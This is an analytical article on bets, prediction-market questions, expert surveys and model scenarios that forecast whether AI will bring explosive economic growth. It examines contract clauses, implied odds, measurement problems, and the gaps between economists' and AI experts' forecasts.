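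More people seem to have joined the bet since. On 9 November EconoTimes, summarising a post by the economist Arnold Kling, reported that Dwarkesh Patel had bet on fast growth and Robin Hanson against it. It also reported that Moll now stands to lose $80,000 or win $20,000, exactly double his position in August, which would fit a second bet on the same terms as MacAskill's. The published contract mentions neither Patel nor Hanson, so their involvement rests on Kling's account. Hanson has long argued that AI able to do all human work would bring explosive growth, so if he did bet against fast growth, he probably doubts that it will come by the bet's deadline more than he doubts that AI could cause it.

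### What the clauses prevent

The contract names a single data series, BEA's real GDP per person, so nobody can argue later about which agency or price index to use. BEA currently states the series in 2017 dollars. When it moves to a later reference year, it will rescale all past figures by the same factor, leaving growth rates unchanged. The bettors also accept the faults of the series, including its sensitivity to how BEA adjusts AI prices for quality.

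Moll added the previous-peak rule on 15 August to exclude recoveries. If output per person fell from 100 to 85 in a slump and returned to 100 a year later, growth that year would be 17.6 per cent, but the fast side wouldn't win because output would be no higher than before the slump. Output would have to reach 115, a rise of 35 per cent from 85, for the fast side to win. The rule can never help the fast side, because the previous peak is always at least as high as output a year earlier.

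The same day, MacAskill posted a clause that protects his own side by limiting the population figure to human beings. Without it, the fast side could lose even if output per human rose 20 per cent. If statisticians added AI systems equal to 10 per cent of the population, recorded growth would be only 9 per cent.

The contract also sets rules for revisions. The fast side wins as soon as any BEA release shows a rise of more than 15.5 per cent. If a release shows between 14.5 and 15.5 per cent, the bettors wait for BEA's third estimate of that quarter. Revisions after the bet has settled can't reopen it. The band looks wide enough for ordinary revisions, since even BEA's large revision to third-quarter growth in 2026 changed growth over the full year by only about 0.2 points. But nobody knows how large revisions would be in an economy growing 15 per cent a year, where prices and products would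 be changing much faster.

These rules slightly favour the fast side. It would win as soon as BEA published a figure of 15.8 per cent, even if BEA later cut it to 14.9. It would also win if BEA first published 14.3 and later raised it to 15.6. For the last quarter of 2033, however, a first estimate of 14.3 would end the bet in the sceptics' favour.

If BEA stops publishing the series, or the result is disputed for some other reason, a neutral arbiter decides. This is the weakest clause, because the bettors haven't named the arbiter or said how they will choose one. They might have to agree on an arbiter when each side already knows which answer would cost them money.

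### Why the odds are not a forecast

At 4 to 1 odds, anyone who thinks the chance of fast growth is above 20 per cent can expect to gain from MacAskill's side of the bet, and anyone who thinks it is lower can expect to gain from Moll's. Both could therefore accept the odds without believing that the chance is 20 per cent, and their estimates could be very far apart.

A dollar may also be worth less in a much richer world. Let p be the chance of fast growth, v the worth of a dollar in that world compared with a dollar in an ordinary one, and q the chance that the winner gets paid and lives to use the money. A bettor on the fast side gains on average if

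p × 4 × v × q > 1 − p,

which means that p has to be above

1 ÷ (1 + 4vq).

| Circumstances | v | q | Chance of fast growth needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money keeps its worth, payment certain | 1 | 1 | 20% |
| People are 15% richer | 0.87 | 1 | 22% |
| People are twice as rich | 0.5 | 1 | 33% |
| Twice as rich, 80% chance of payment | 0.5 | 0.8 | 38% |
| Four times as rich, 50% chance of payment | 0.25 | 0.5 | 67% |

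The table uses the common assumption that an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who is twice as rich. Under that assumption, one year of 15 per cent growth hardly changes the odds. The effect is large only if the boom has already lasted several years or the bettor has grown rich from AI shares.

The same discount makes a loss matter less to the sceptics. If a dollar will be worth half as much to Ho in a boom, he gains on average from his bets as long as the chance of a boom is below 33 per cent. If everyone discounted money this way, 4 to 1 odds would correspond to a 33 per cent chance of fast growth instead of 20 per cent.

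Under the contract, the bet is an honour commitment backed by reputation, and no third party holds the stakes in escrow, so payment is uncertain. The amounts rise with consumer prices, so inflation can't erode them. MacAskill has arranged for his winnings to go to a charity that works on AI safety or other threats to human survival. The value of winning therefore depends, for him, on how useful a donation would be during a boom. A donation then might be exceptionally useful, or too late to do any good.

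Catastrophe is harder to bet on, because someone who agrees with Yudkowsky and expects ordinary growth until AI kills everyone would lose this bet or never collect. People who worry about extinction have therefore made bets in which they receive the money first. In a bet discussed at Econlib (2017), the economist Bryan Caplan paid Yudkowsky at the start, and Yudkowsky has to repay a larger sum if AI hasn't ended the world by the deadline.

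A sceptic who pays first takes on the risk of non-payment. Vasco Grilo paid Greg Colbourn €10,000 in 2024 and is due €20,000 in early 2028 if AI hasn't killed everyone. Grilo discounted future money at 5 per cent a year, so he needed €12,000 back after three years and eight months to break even. He calculated that the bet was worth making if he expected to receive at least 60 per cent of the €20,000.

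### Barnett's bets on world output

In 2023 the AI forecaster Matthew Barnett made two similar bets with much later deadlines. Both use the definition of explosive growth that Erdil and Besiroglu adopted the same year, world output at least 30 per cent above its previous peak. Caplan, in *Explosive Growth Bet*, gives the terms:

| | 2026 bet | Barnett and Ted Sanders | Barnett and Caplan |
|---|---|---|---|
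| Fast side wins if | US output per person rises 15% above its peak | World output or energy use rises more than 30% above its peak | World output rises more than 30% above its peak |
| Deadline | End of 2033 | 1 January 2043 | 1 January 2043 |
| Stakes | $60,000 against $240,000 | $1,000 against $4,000 | $500 against $2,000 |
| Stakes rise with | Consumer prices | US share prices | US share prices |
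| Implied chance | 20% | 20% | 20% |

All three imply a 20 per cent chance, although the events can't be equally likely. Sanders gave Barnett the same odds as Caplan did, but with an extra way to win. People seem to choose 4 to 1 partly because it is a convenient round number.

The odds of a bet can be far from a bettor's beliefs, as Sanders's case shows. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) defines transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at or below the cost of human labour. If Sanders also gave Barnett's conditions a 1 per cent chance, he would expect to gain 0.99 × $1,000 − 0.01 × $4,000 = $950.

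Both of Barnett's bets set the stakes in shares of a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index of large US companies. Caplan's reason was that $2,000 would be trivial in 2043 if Barnett was right. Suppose share prices triple by 2043 in an ordinary economy but rise fifteenfold in an AI boom. Barnett would pay Sanders $3,000 if he lost and receive $60,000 if he won, so the odds in dollars would be 20 to 1. If a dollar were worth only a fifth as much to him in the boom, the odds would be back to 4 to 1. The 2026 bet indexes its stakes to consumer prices, which preserves what they can buy but doesn't adjust for people getting richer.

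Caplan argued that many bottlenecks, above all political ones, will hold AI back. He asked how world output could "more than double in a year" when building permits take a decade. But Barnett only needs output to rise 30 per cent above its previous peak, so Caplan was arguing against a much more extreme event than the one he bet on. His point about permits still has some force against a 30 per cent rise.

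Caplan's terms, as he printed them, don't specify a data source for world output or a method for converting currencies. They also cancel the bet if either man dies before it resolves, so neither would owe anything if a catastrophe killed them both.

### Energy as a physical measure

Sanders's bet also pays Barnett if world primary energy consumption rises more than 30 per cent above its peak. Primary energy is the energy in fuels and other natural sources before conversion into electricity or motion. Measuring it requires no price index and no decision about whether AI's purchases are final goods. In Korinek's example of two islands, the AIs' rapid growth would barely appear in human GDP, but their energy use would rise if they ran far more machines. Energy use would also rise in Trammell's economy of new goods if making those goods took a lot of power.

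The world uses about 600 exajoules of primary energy a year, and the total usually grows 1 or 2 per cent. A rise of 30 per cent would take another 180 exajoules, nearly twice what the United States uses. An AI boom that came mostly from better software might never need that much extra energy, so low energy growth would be weak evidence that AI had changed little.

Energy statistics also depend on how statisticians count solar electricity. Some count only the electricity itself, while others count the fuel that a power station would have burned to produce it, which is about two and a half times as much energy. If an AI boom added 100 exajoules of solar electricity in a year, primary energy would rise about 17 per cent by the first method and about 42 per cent by the second. A bet on energy therefore needs a named data series as much as a bet on output does.

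METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a pilot study from an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked forecasters whether much faster AI progress would have extreme effects on society. One example of such an effect was world energy consumption doubling or halving within a year. The halving criterion would cover disasters that none of Barnett's conditions can detect.

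### Questions on Metaculus

Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, has a question on the year in which real world GDP will "first exceed 130% of its highest level from any previous year". In July 2025 the median forecast was October 2050, according to Metaculus' *When will we have transformative AI?* (2023), which lists the GDP question as a related one. By October the median was January 2055, and by February 2026 it was October 2059, in a copy kept by Longterm Wiki. The median moved nine years later in about seven months, while AI was improving fast. There were 114 forecasters in both October and February, so revisions by a few of them may explain the later part of the shift.

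Several forecasts concern nearly the same event as Barnett's bets. At the end of 2024, the 37 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will Bryan Caplan win his bet* gave Caplan an 84.4 per cent chance of winning. Manifold's *Will the world economy grow by more than 30%*, a play-money prediction market in which the share price represents the probability, had 30 traders in July 2025.

| Forecast | Chance that world output rises more than 30% above its peak | Deadline | Date of forecast |
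|---|---|---|---|
| Barnett's bet with Caplan (implied by the odds) | 20% | Start of 2043 | July 2023 |
| Metaculus, on Caplan's bet | 16% | Start of 2043 | End of 2024 |
| Manifold | 45% | Start of 2043 | July 2025 |
| Longterm Wiki's copy of the Metaculus date question | 25% | August 2038 | February 2026 |

No news between the end of 2024 and July 2025 seems large enough to explain a rise from 16 to 45 per cent. The groups were small and made up of different people, and their forecasts reflect who took part as much as the prospects for growth. All the forecasts predate the AI advances of mid and late 2026.

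Metaculus forecasts also conflict with each other. In November 2025, the median of 36 forecasts on Barnett's (2020) question, *What will the world real GDP growth rate be in 2030?*, was 3.79 per cent. The page also shows a forecast of the highest annual growth this century, with a median of 11.2 per cent from 51 forecasters. Those forecasters gave about a 25 per cent chance that growth would pass 30 per cent before 2101, while the forecasters on the date question thought it as likely as not by the 2050s.

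Other questions ask what would follow from human-level AI:

- Metaculus' *If human-level artificial intelligence is developed, will World GDP grow* (2020) asks whether world output will grow at least 30 per cent in any of the next 15 years. In October 2025, 174 forecasters put the chance at 58 per cent, close to Davidson's 60. The title has no previous-peak rule, so a recovery from a disaster could count.
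- Metaculus' *Five years after AGI* asks for the world's average annual growth at that point. The median was 9.27 per cent in October 2024, from 25 forecasters. The title doesn't say over how many years to take the average.
- A question by a user called nostramus quotes Cotra's definition of transformative AI, then asks how many years "before (or after)" AGI output will first be 25 per cent above every previous year. In February 2026 the median was 4.07 years, from 66 forecasters. The number presumably means years after AGI, but the title could be read either way. The question also drops Cotra's condition that everyone who could profit from the software uses it.

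The last two forecasts are hard to reconcile, since one is for growth of 25 per cent about four years after AGI and the other is for only 9 per cent a year later.

Metaculus also turned Christiano's test into a question, *Will there be a complete 4 year interval* (2018), on whether world output will double over four years before it first doubles in one. In April 2025, 221 forecasters gave this a 57 per cent chance, and the figure was the same in October. On a second Metaculus question, *Will a 8-year gross world product doubling complete before a 2-year doubling* (2022), 45 forecasters gave a 61 per cent chance in September.

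The title doesn't cover the case in which output never doubles at either speed. In *Will there be a 4 year interval in which world output doubles*, Kiely (2020) asked whether any such doubling would happen before 2050, and 92 forecasters gave it 43 per cent in October 2025. Christiano's question is due to resolve in 2050 and a yes requires a four-year doubling by then, so its probability can't be above 43 per cent unless forecasters leave out the futures in which output never doubles that fast. If they do, 57 per cent is a forecast about the kind of takeoff, not about whether one will happen. Both questions stop taking forecasts in 2030, so the numbers won't change over the last 20 years.

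A long averaging period doesn't guarantee sustained growth either. In June 2025, the median of 36 forecasters on Metaculus' *When will the 10-year average Gross World Product growth rate exceed 6%?* (2020) was December 2052. One year of 30 per cent growth and nine of 3.7 per cent would be enough to bring the average above 6 per cent.

### Questions on Manifold

Manifold has asked its 30 per cent question with several deadlines. In July 2025, the price for growth that fast before 2027 was 3 per cent, with 19 traders. The 2035 version was at 25 per cent in May, with 44 traders. The 2027 price is probably too high, but traders had little reason to correct it. Someone certain that such growth wouldn't happen by then could buy "no" for 97 and collect 100 about 18 months later, a gain of 3 per cent in play money.

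The question uses the previous-peak rule. A commenter illustrated the rule's effect with 2021, when world output grew strongly but, by the commenter's figure, ended only 2.6 per cent above its level before the pandemic.

The rest of the wording is looser than in the 2026 bet. The question defines world output as the sum of countries' gross national product, which is harmless because income one country pays abroad is income another receives. A more serious problem is that a figure from the World Bank, the IMF, the United Nations or another credible institution is enough for a yes, and the question's creator can exclude sources he considers unreliable. Suppose rich countries produce 60 per cent of world output at market exchange rates and 40 per cent at purchasing power parity. If they grow 48 per cent and the rest grow 5 per cent, world output grows 31 per cent at market exchange rates but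 22 per cent at purchasing power parity, so the choice of source would decide the result.

In September 2025 Manifold also listed a 28 per cent chance that real world growth would exceed 21 per cent by the end of the century. This is inconsistent with a 45 per cent chance of growth above 30 per cent before 2043, since any year that passes the higher threshold also passes the lower one.

Manifold's *Developed country GDP grows > 20% due to AI by 2030?* had only seven traders in August 2025, who put the chance at 26 per cent. According to its description, no developed country has ever grown this fast, but Ireland did in 2015. The question covers any highly developed country with more than two million people, so Ireland would qualify again if an AI company moved its models there for tax reasons. Traders would then have to argue about whether the resulting growth was "due to AI".

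Manifold's *World GDP grows by an order of magnitude in 10 years?* stood at a 10 per cent probability in May 2025, with 16 traders. A tenfold rise requires growth of about 26 per cent a year, but the criteria don't specify real or nominal GDP. If nominal GDP counts, 10 per cent real growth with 15 per cent inflation would be enough.

Caplan's bet with Holden Karnofsky deals with bad measurement by not relying on official figures. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan promises to pay Karnofsky $5,000 if Caplan himself finds it plausible that world output boomed or collapsed in any year up to the end of 2044, judging output "conceptually, as opposed to officially". This avoids disputes over data series, but it leaves Caplan to decide whether he owes the money.

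## The 2026 surveys and scenarios that forecast growth

People who bet on growth or forecast it on websites choose to take part, so their odds don't show what economists or AI researchers in general expect. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) instead reports forecasts from people the researchers invited. The researchers, who include Philip Trammell, work at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, the Forecasting Research Institute and several universities. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they collected forecasts for the US economy from 69 economists, 27 people at AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 "superforecasters" (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and 401 members of the public.

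The survey took eight hours on average, and only about 3 per cent of the invited experts finished it. The economists who finished were younger, more often European and less cited than those invited. Karger and colleagues weighted the answers to correct for experience and region, but this made little difference to the growth forecasts.

Respondents gave one set of forecasts for the future as they expected it and others for three scenarios of what AI can do by the end of 2030:

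- **Slow:** AI is a capable assistant. It writes literature reviews as well as a good PhD student and handles half of the freelance software jobs that take a person a day.
- **Moderate:** AI does almost all freelance software jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It cuts years of research to months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory.

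An ability counted only if AI could perform it as cheaply and reliably as a person, but respondents could assume that companies would be slow to use AI. Part of the slow scenario already looks dated, because Cotra reported in March 2026 that a model completed about half of 12-hour software tasks.

| | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of slow progress | 39% | 38% | 45% | 41% |
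| Chance of moderate progress | 47% | 46% | 42% | 41% |
| Chance of rapid progress | 14% | 16% | 13% | 18% |
| Growth per year, 2025–29 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.4% |
| The same, if progress is rapid | 3.3% | 3.7% | 3.7% | 3.5% |
| Growth per year, 2045–49 | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| The same, if progress is rapid | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% | 4.5% |

The AI experts are the company staff and policy researchers combined. The chances are averages, and the growth rates are medians.

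The economists' median forecast for growth after rapid progress is 3.5 per cent in 2045–49. The study's abstract instead gives "around 4%" for experts by 2050, which matches the median of all respondents for 2045–49. No group expected growth close to Davidson's 30 per cent.

The forecasts for 2025–29 are a poor test of what powerful AI would do, because that period ends at the start of 2030 and the scenarios describe AI at the end of that year. The forecasts for the later period are a better test. The median economist expects that about 15 years after AI surpasses people at most tasks, output will double every 20 years instead of every 28. The same economists expect total factor productivity to grow 2.5 per cent a year in that case, just below the 2.7 per cent at which Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal's threshold begins.

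In their written reasons, economists most often cited slow and uneven adoption, comparing AI with electricity, cars and personal computers. They also mentioned trade wars, an ageing population, lower immigration, and shortages of energy and chips. One wrote that "Power plants and robots need to be built first." That is a good reason to expect little extra growth before 2030, but a weaker one for the late 2040s, unless AI takes as long to raise productivity as the electric motor did. Karger and colleagues also showed respondents a good deal of historical data, and accept that this may have pulled forecasts towards historical trends. Davidson's 2021 report relied on an economist survey with a similar weakness.

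### The chance of very fast growth

Karger and colleagues' charts group all growth above 10 per cent together, so they don't show the chance of 15 or 30 per cent. But each respondent also named a growth rate that they thought had only a one-in-ten chance of being too low. For 2045–49, those rates were:

| | Median respondent | Highest quarter of respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Economists | 5.0% | 6.9% or more |
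| Economists, if progress is rapid | 7.0% | 10.0% or more |
| AI experts | 5.3% | 10.0% or more |
| AI experts, if progress is rapid | 9.3% | 15.9% or more |

Even in the rapid scenario, the median economist saw at most a 10 per cent chance of growth above 7 per cent. A quarter of the AI experts saw at least a 10 per cent chance of growth of 15.9 per cent or more a year, averaged over five years. A quarter also had a central forecast of 10 per cent or more for this scenario. Only 47 AI experts answered the question, so a quarter is about a dozen people.

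Medians also hide respondents who expect extreme outcomes. One superforecaster gave a 40 per cent chance of human extinction if developers build artificial general intelligence, and entered −100 per cent growth as the low forecast for 2050. An economist did the same, and entered 20 per cent for a best case of "material utopia for all".

### Anthropic's three scenarios for 2030

The Anthropic Institute's model, which supplied some of the productivity estimates compared earlier, starts from assumptions about AI and calculates growth from them. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, divide all work into tasks. AI can affect only cognitive ones, such as reviewing a contract. It either helps a worker do them or does them alone, and people who lose cognitive jobs have to look for work elsewhere. To a first approximation, AI raises total factor productivity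 by

0.6 × m × d × a,

where 0.6 is labour's share of income, m is the share of people's tasks that AI can affect, d is how often people use it for those tasks, and a is the gain each time, in logarithms.

| At the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI can affect (m) | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people use it for them (d) | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain per use | 35% | 57% | 123% |
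| Share of uses in which AI works alone | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per task automated | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| GDP above its path without AI | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32.4% |
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

The last scenario is extreme because every input is high at once. Measured in logarithms, m, d and a are each less than twice their values in the substantial scenario, but multiplying them together makes the productivity gain more than four times as large. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a web page where readers can try their own inputs, adds that this scenario would probably require rapid adoption and AI that improves itself. It puts US GDP then at $44.4 trillion in 2025 prices, compared with about $33.5 trillion without AI.

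The same page gives growth of 15 per cent a year and a doubling time of 4.5 years, although output growing 15 per cent a year takes 5.0 years to double. The figures don't match because the paper reports growth as a change in logarithms. A log change of 0.154 multiplies output by e^0.154 = 1.166, so growth is 16.6 per cent in the usual sense, and the doubling time is ln 2 ÷ 0.154 = 4.5 years. Output per person would rise about 16 per cent, enough for MacAskill's side to win the 2026 bet.

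The extreme scenario also needs an enormous amount of investment. Productivity rises only 13 per cent, and most of the remaining gain in GDP comes from a capital stock 56 per cent larger than it would have been without AI. Capital in the model starts at about three and a half years of output, so the extra capital is worth about two years of output. Adding it between mid-2026 and the start of 2030 would take roughly half of GDP each year on top of ordinary investment. Cheaper chips and foreign money could reduce the burden, but the model doesn't specify who would save that much. If investors respond less strongly to higher returns, GDP ends up 21 per cent above its path without AI instead of 32 per cent.

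In other ways the model may understate growth. It leaves out rapid progress in robotics, and faster research in the model adds less than 1 per cent to the stock of ideas by 2030. Some economists who read a draft thought the extreme case was closer to a thought experiment, while others thought the model underestimated how much AI could speed up technology.

Anthropic, which sells AI, published the scenarios about two months before it sold shares to the public. They are unlikely to be purely promotional, though, because they include a forecast of 18 per cent unemployment among office workers and professionals. Reviewers of the draft included Daron Acemoglu and Benjamin Moll, both sceptical of rapid growth, but Anthropic didn't ask reviewers to endorse its conclusions.

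In August 2026, Anthropic also asked 10,980 American adults what they expected AI to do, and ran their answers through the model. The median result was growth of 5.3 per cent over the year to the start of 2030, which corresponds to an average of about 3.7 per cent for 2025–29. The public in Karger and colleagues' survey forecast 2.4 per cent. The surveys were months apart and polled different people, but the gap suggests many people expect capable AI without expecting the growth this model derives from it.

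### A collection of forecasts from 0.07 to 30 per cent

Published forecasts vary far more than the survey's medians. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, by the economist Tom Cunningham (2025), lists 14 estimates of how much AI will add to annual growth. Ten are no higher than 1.5 percentage points, including those of Acemoglu, the investment bank Goldman Sachs, the IMF and researchers writing for the European Central Bank (ECB). The estimate from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, is a little higher. Korinek and Suh's simulation of full automation and Epoch AI's GATE model give the highest estimates. People at AI companies also tend to give high figures, such as Amodei's 10 to 15 per cent.

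The numbers aren't directly comparable, because they cover different places and quantities:

| Forecast | Figure in the collection | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.07 | US total factor productivity, over ten years |
| IMF | 0.2 | European productivity, over five years |
| ECB | 0.29 | Euro-area total factor productivity, over ten years |
| Goldman Sachs | 1.5 | US labour productivity, in the ten years after widespread adoption |
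| BIS | 2.5 | Output, assuming that AI adds 1.5 points to productivity growth |
| Korinek and Suh | 18 | Total growth, if AI automates all work within 20 years |
| GATE | 30 | Total growth of world output by 2035 |

The last two figures are total growth rates rather than additions to growth. Subtracting ordinary growth would lower them by 2 or 3 points, which matters little for rates that high. Differences in what is measured matter more for the lowest figures in the table, because a gain in total factor productivity usually leads to a larger gain in output once firms invest more.

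The low forecasts are also less independent than they look. The IMF and ECB estimates both use Acemoglu's method. The IMF also reuses his figures for the share of exposed tasks worth automating and the saving on each, so any error in them affects both his forecast and the IMF's. The BIS took its 1.5 points from earlier work, including Goldman Sachs's. At the high end, Ege Erdil, GATE's lead author, says he doesn't personally predict average US growth of 30 per cent over the next ten years.

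AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) calculates that the gap between the lowest and highest forecasts approaches a quadrillion dollars by 2035. The gap is that large only if the 30 per cent growth figure is treated as the same kind of forecast as the others.

### Do they disagree about AI or about growth?

An AI researcher might forecast faster growth than an economist because she expects more capable AI, or because she expects the same AI to have a larger effect. Cunningham thinks the main disagreement is about how capable AI will become, while Karger and colleagues conclude that it is about how much equally capable AI would affect growth.

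Their survey makes it possible to separate the two explanations roughly. For 2045–49, economists' median growth forecasts were 2.0 per cent after slow progress, 2.8 after moderate and 3.5 after rapid. The AI experts' were 2.6, 4.0 and 5.3. Weighting each scenario by its probability gives the economists' expected growth:

0.386 × 2.0 + 0.474 × 2.8 + 0.140 × 3.5 = 2.6 per cent.

One can then swap the probabilities and the growth forecasts between the groups:

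| Chances of each scenario | Growth in each scenario | Expected growth |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' | Economists' | 2.6% |
| AI experts' | Economists' | 2.6% |
| Economists' | AI experts' | 3.6% |
| AI experts' | AI experts' | 3.7% |

Almost the whole gap comes from the growth forecasts. Economists also disagree with one another more about growth within a scenario than about which scenario will happen. Karger and colleagues found that the first kind of disagreement accounted for 16 per cent of the variation in economists' forecasts for 2025–29, and the second for only 0.3 per cent. Most of the rest was each economist's own uncertainty.

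But that 0.3 per cent is small partly because economists expect rapid progress to add little to growth. One economist might give rapid progress a 5 per cent chance and another 25 per cent. If both think it would add one percentage point to growth, their forecasts differ by 0.2 points. If both think it would add 20 points, their forecasts differ by 4. The survey therefore can't show how much disagreement about capability matters in a dispute with people who expect explosive growth, and most of its AI experts didn't expect explosive growth.

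The scenarios also stop in 2030. Someone who chooses "slow" might still expect AI to surpass people at everything by 2040, and one economist wrote that AI would reach the level of the rapid scenario by 2050 in every case. Some of the apparent disagreement about growth in 2045–49 may be disagreement about what AI will be able to do by then.

Chad Jones's work supports Cunningham's side. His paper with Christopher Tonetti suggests that AI will make output about 4 per cent higher by 2040, according to *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*. He also co-wrote the Anthropic model, in which GDP can be 32 per cent higher by 2030. Both models include bottlenecks, though Jones and Tonetti assume tighter ones, so a large part of the difference probably comes from how much work AI does in each model and how soon.

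The Asterisk debate is better evidence for Karger and colleagues, though it involved only two people, because both assumed the same AI capabilities and still disagreed widely about growth. Besiroglu gave a 65 per cent chance of explosive growth lasting at least ten years once AI automates the vast majority of tasks. Clancy gave 10 to 20 per cent, mostly for the low end of explosive growth.

Forecasters therefore disagree both about how capable AI will become and about how much growth capable AI would produce. The lowest published forecasts are low mainly because they describe AI that does a small part of people's work. More capable AI would make those forecasts obsolete, but that alone wouldn't change the mind of an economist who expects 3.5 per cent growth from machines that can do most jobs.

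### Which forecasts give a date?

To date transformative AI by growth, a forecast has to give the chance that growth will cross a threshold by a certain year. Most of these forecasts leave out either the chance or the year:

| Forecast | Can it be read as a date? |
|---|---|
| Karger and colleagues, overall forecasts | Partly: they make very fast US growth look unlikely in two five-year periods |
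| Karger and colleagues, forecasts given rapid progress | No: they estimate growth if such AI exists |
| Anthropic's extreme scenario | No: it has a year but no probability |
| Acemoglu, the IMF and the ECB | No: they estimate the average effect of limited automation |
| GATE | Only as the result of a model, since its lead author is more cautious |

The median economist's overall forecast gives at most a 10 per cent chance of average growth above 5 per cent in 2045–49. That is a confident prediction that the United States won't be growing at 15 or 30 per cent a year then. It doesn't cover 2030 to 2044, so a boom from 2032 to 2042 would be consistent with it.

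Anthropic reports that about 10 per cent of Americans have views in line with its extreme scenario. This is a share of people, not the probability of the scenario. If a reader assumes a 5 per cent chance of the scenario, the model implies at least a 5 per cent chance of 15 per cent growth by 2030.

Cotra's forecasts give dates for AI capabilities, so converting them into dates for growth requires an estimate of the lag between the two. Of the forecasts made in 2026, the most direct forecast of a growth date is the Metaculus question, which has a median of 2059.
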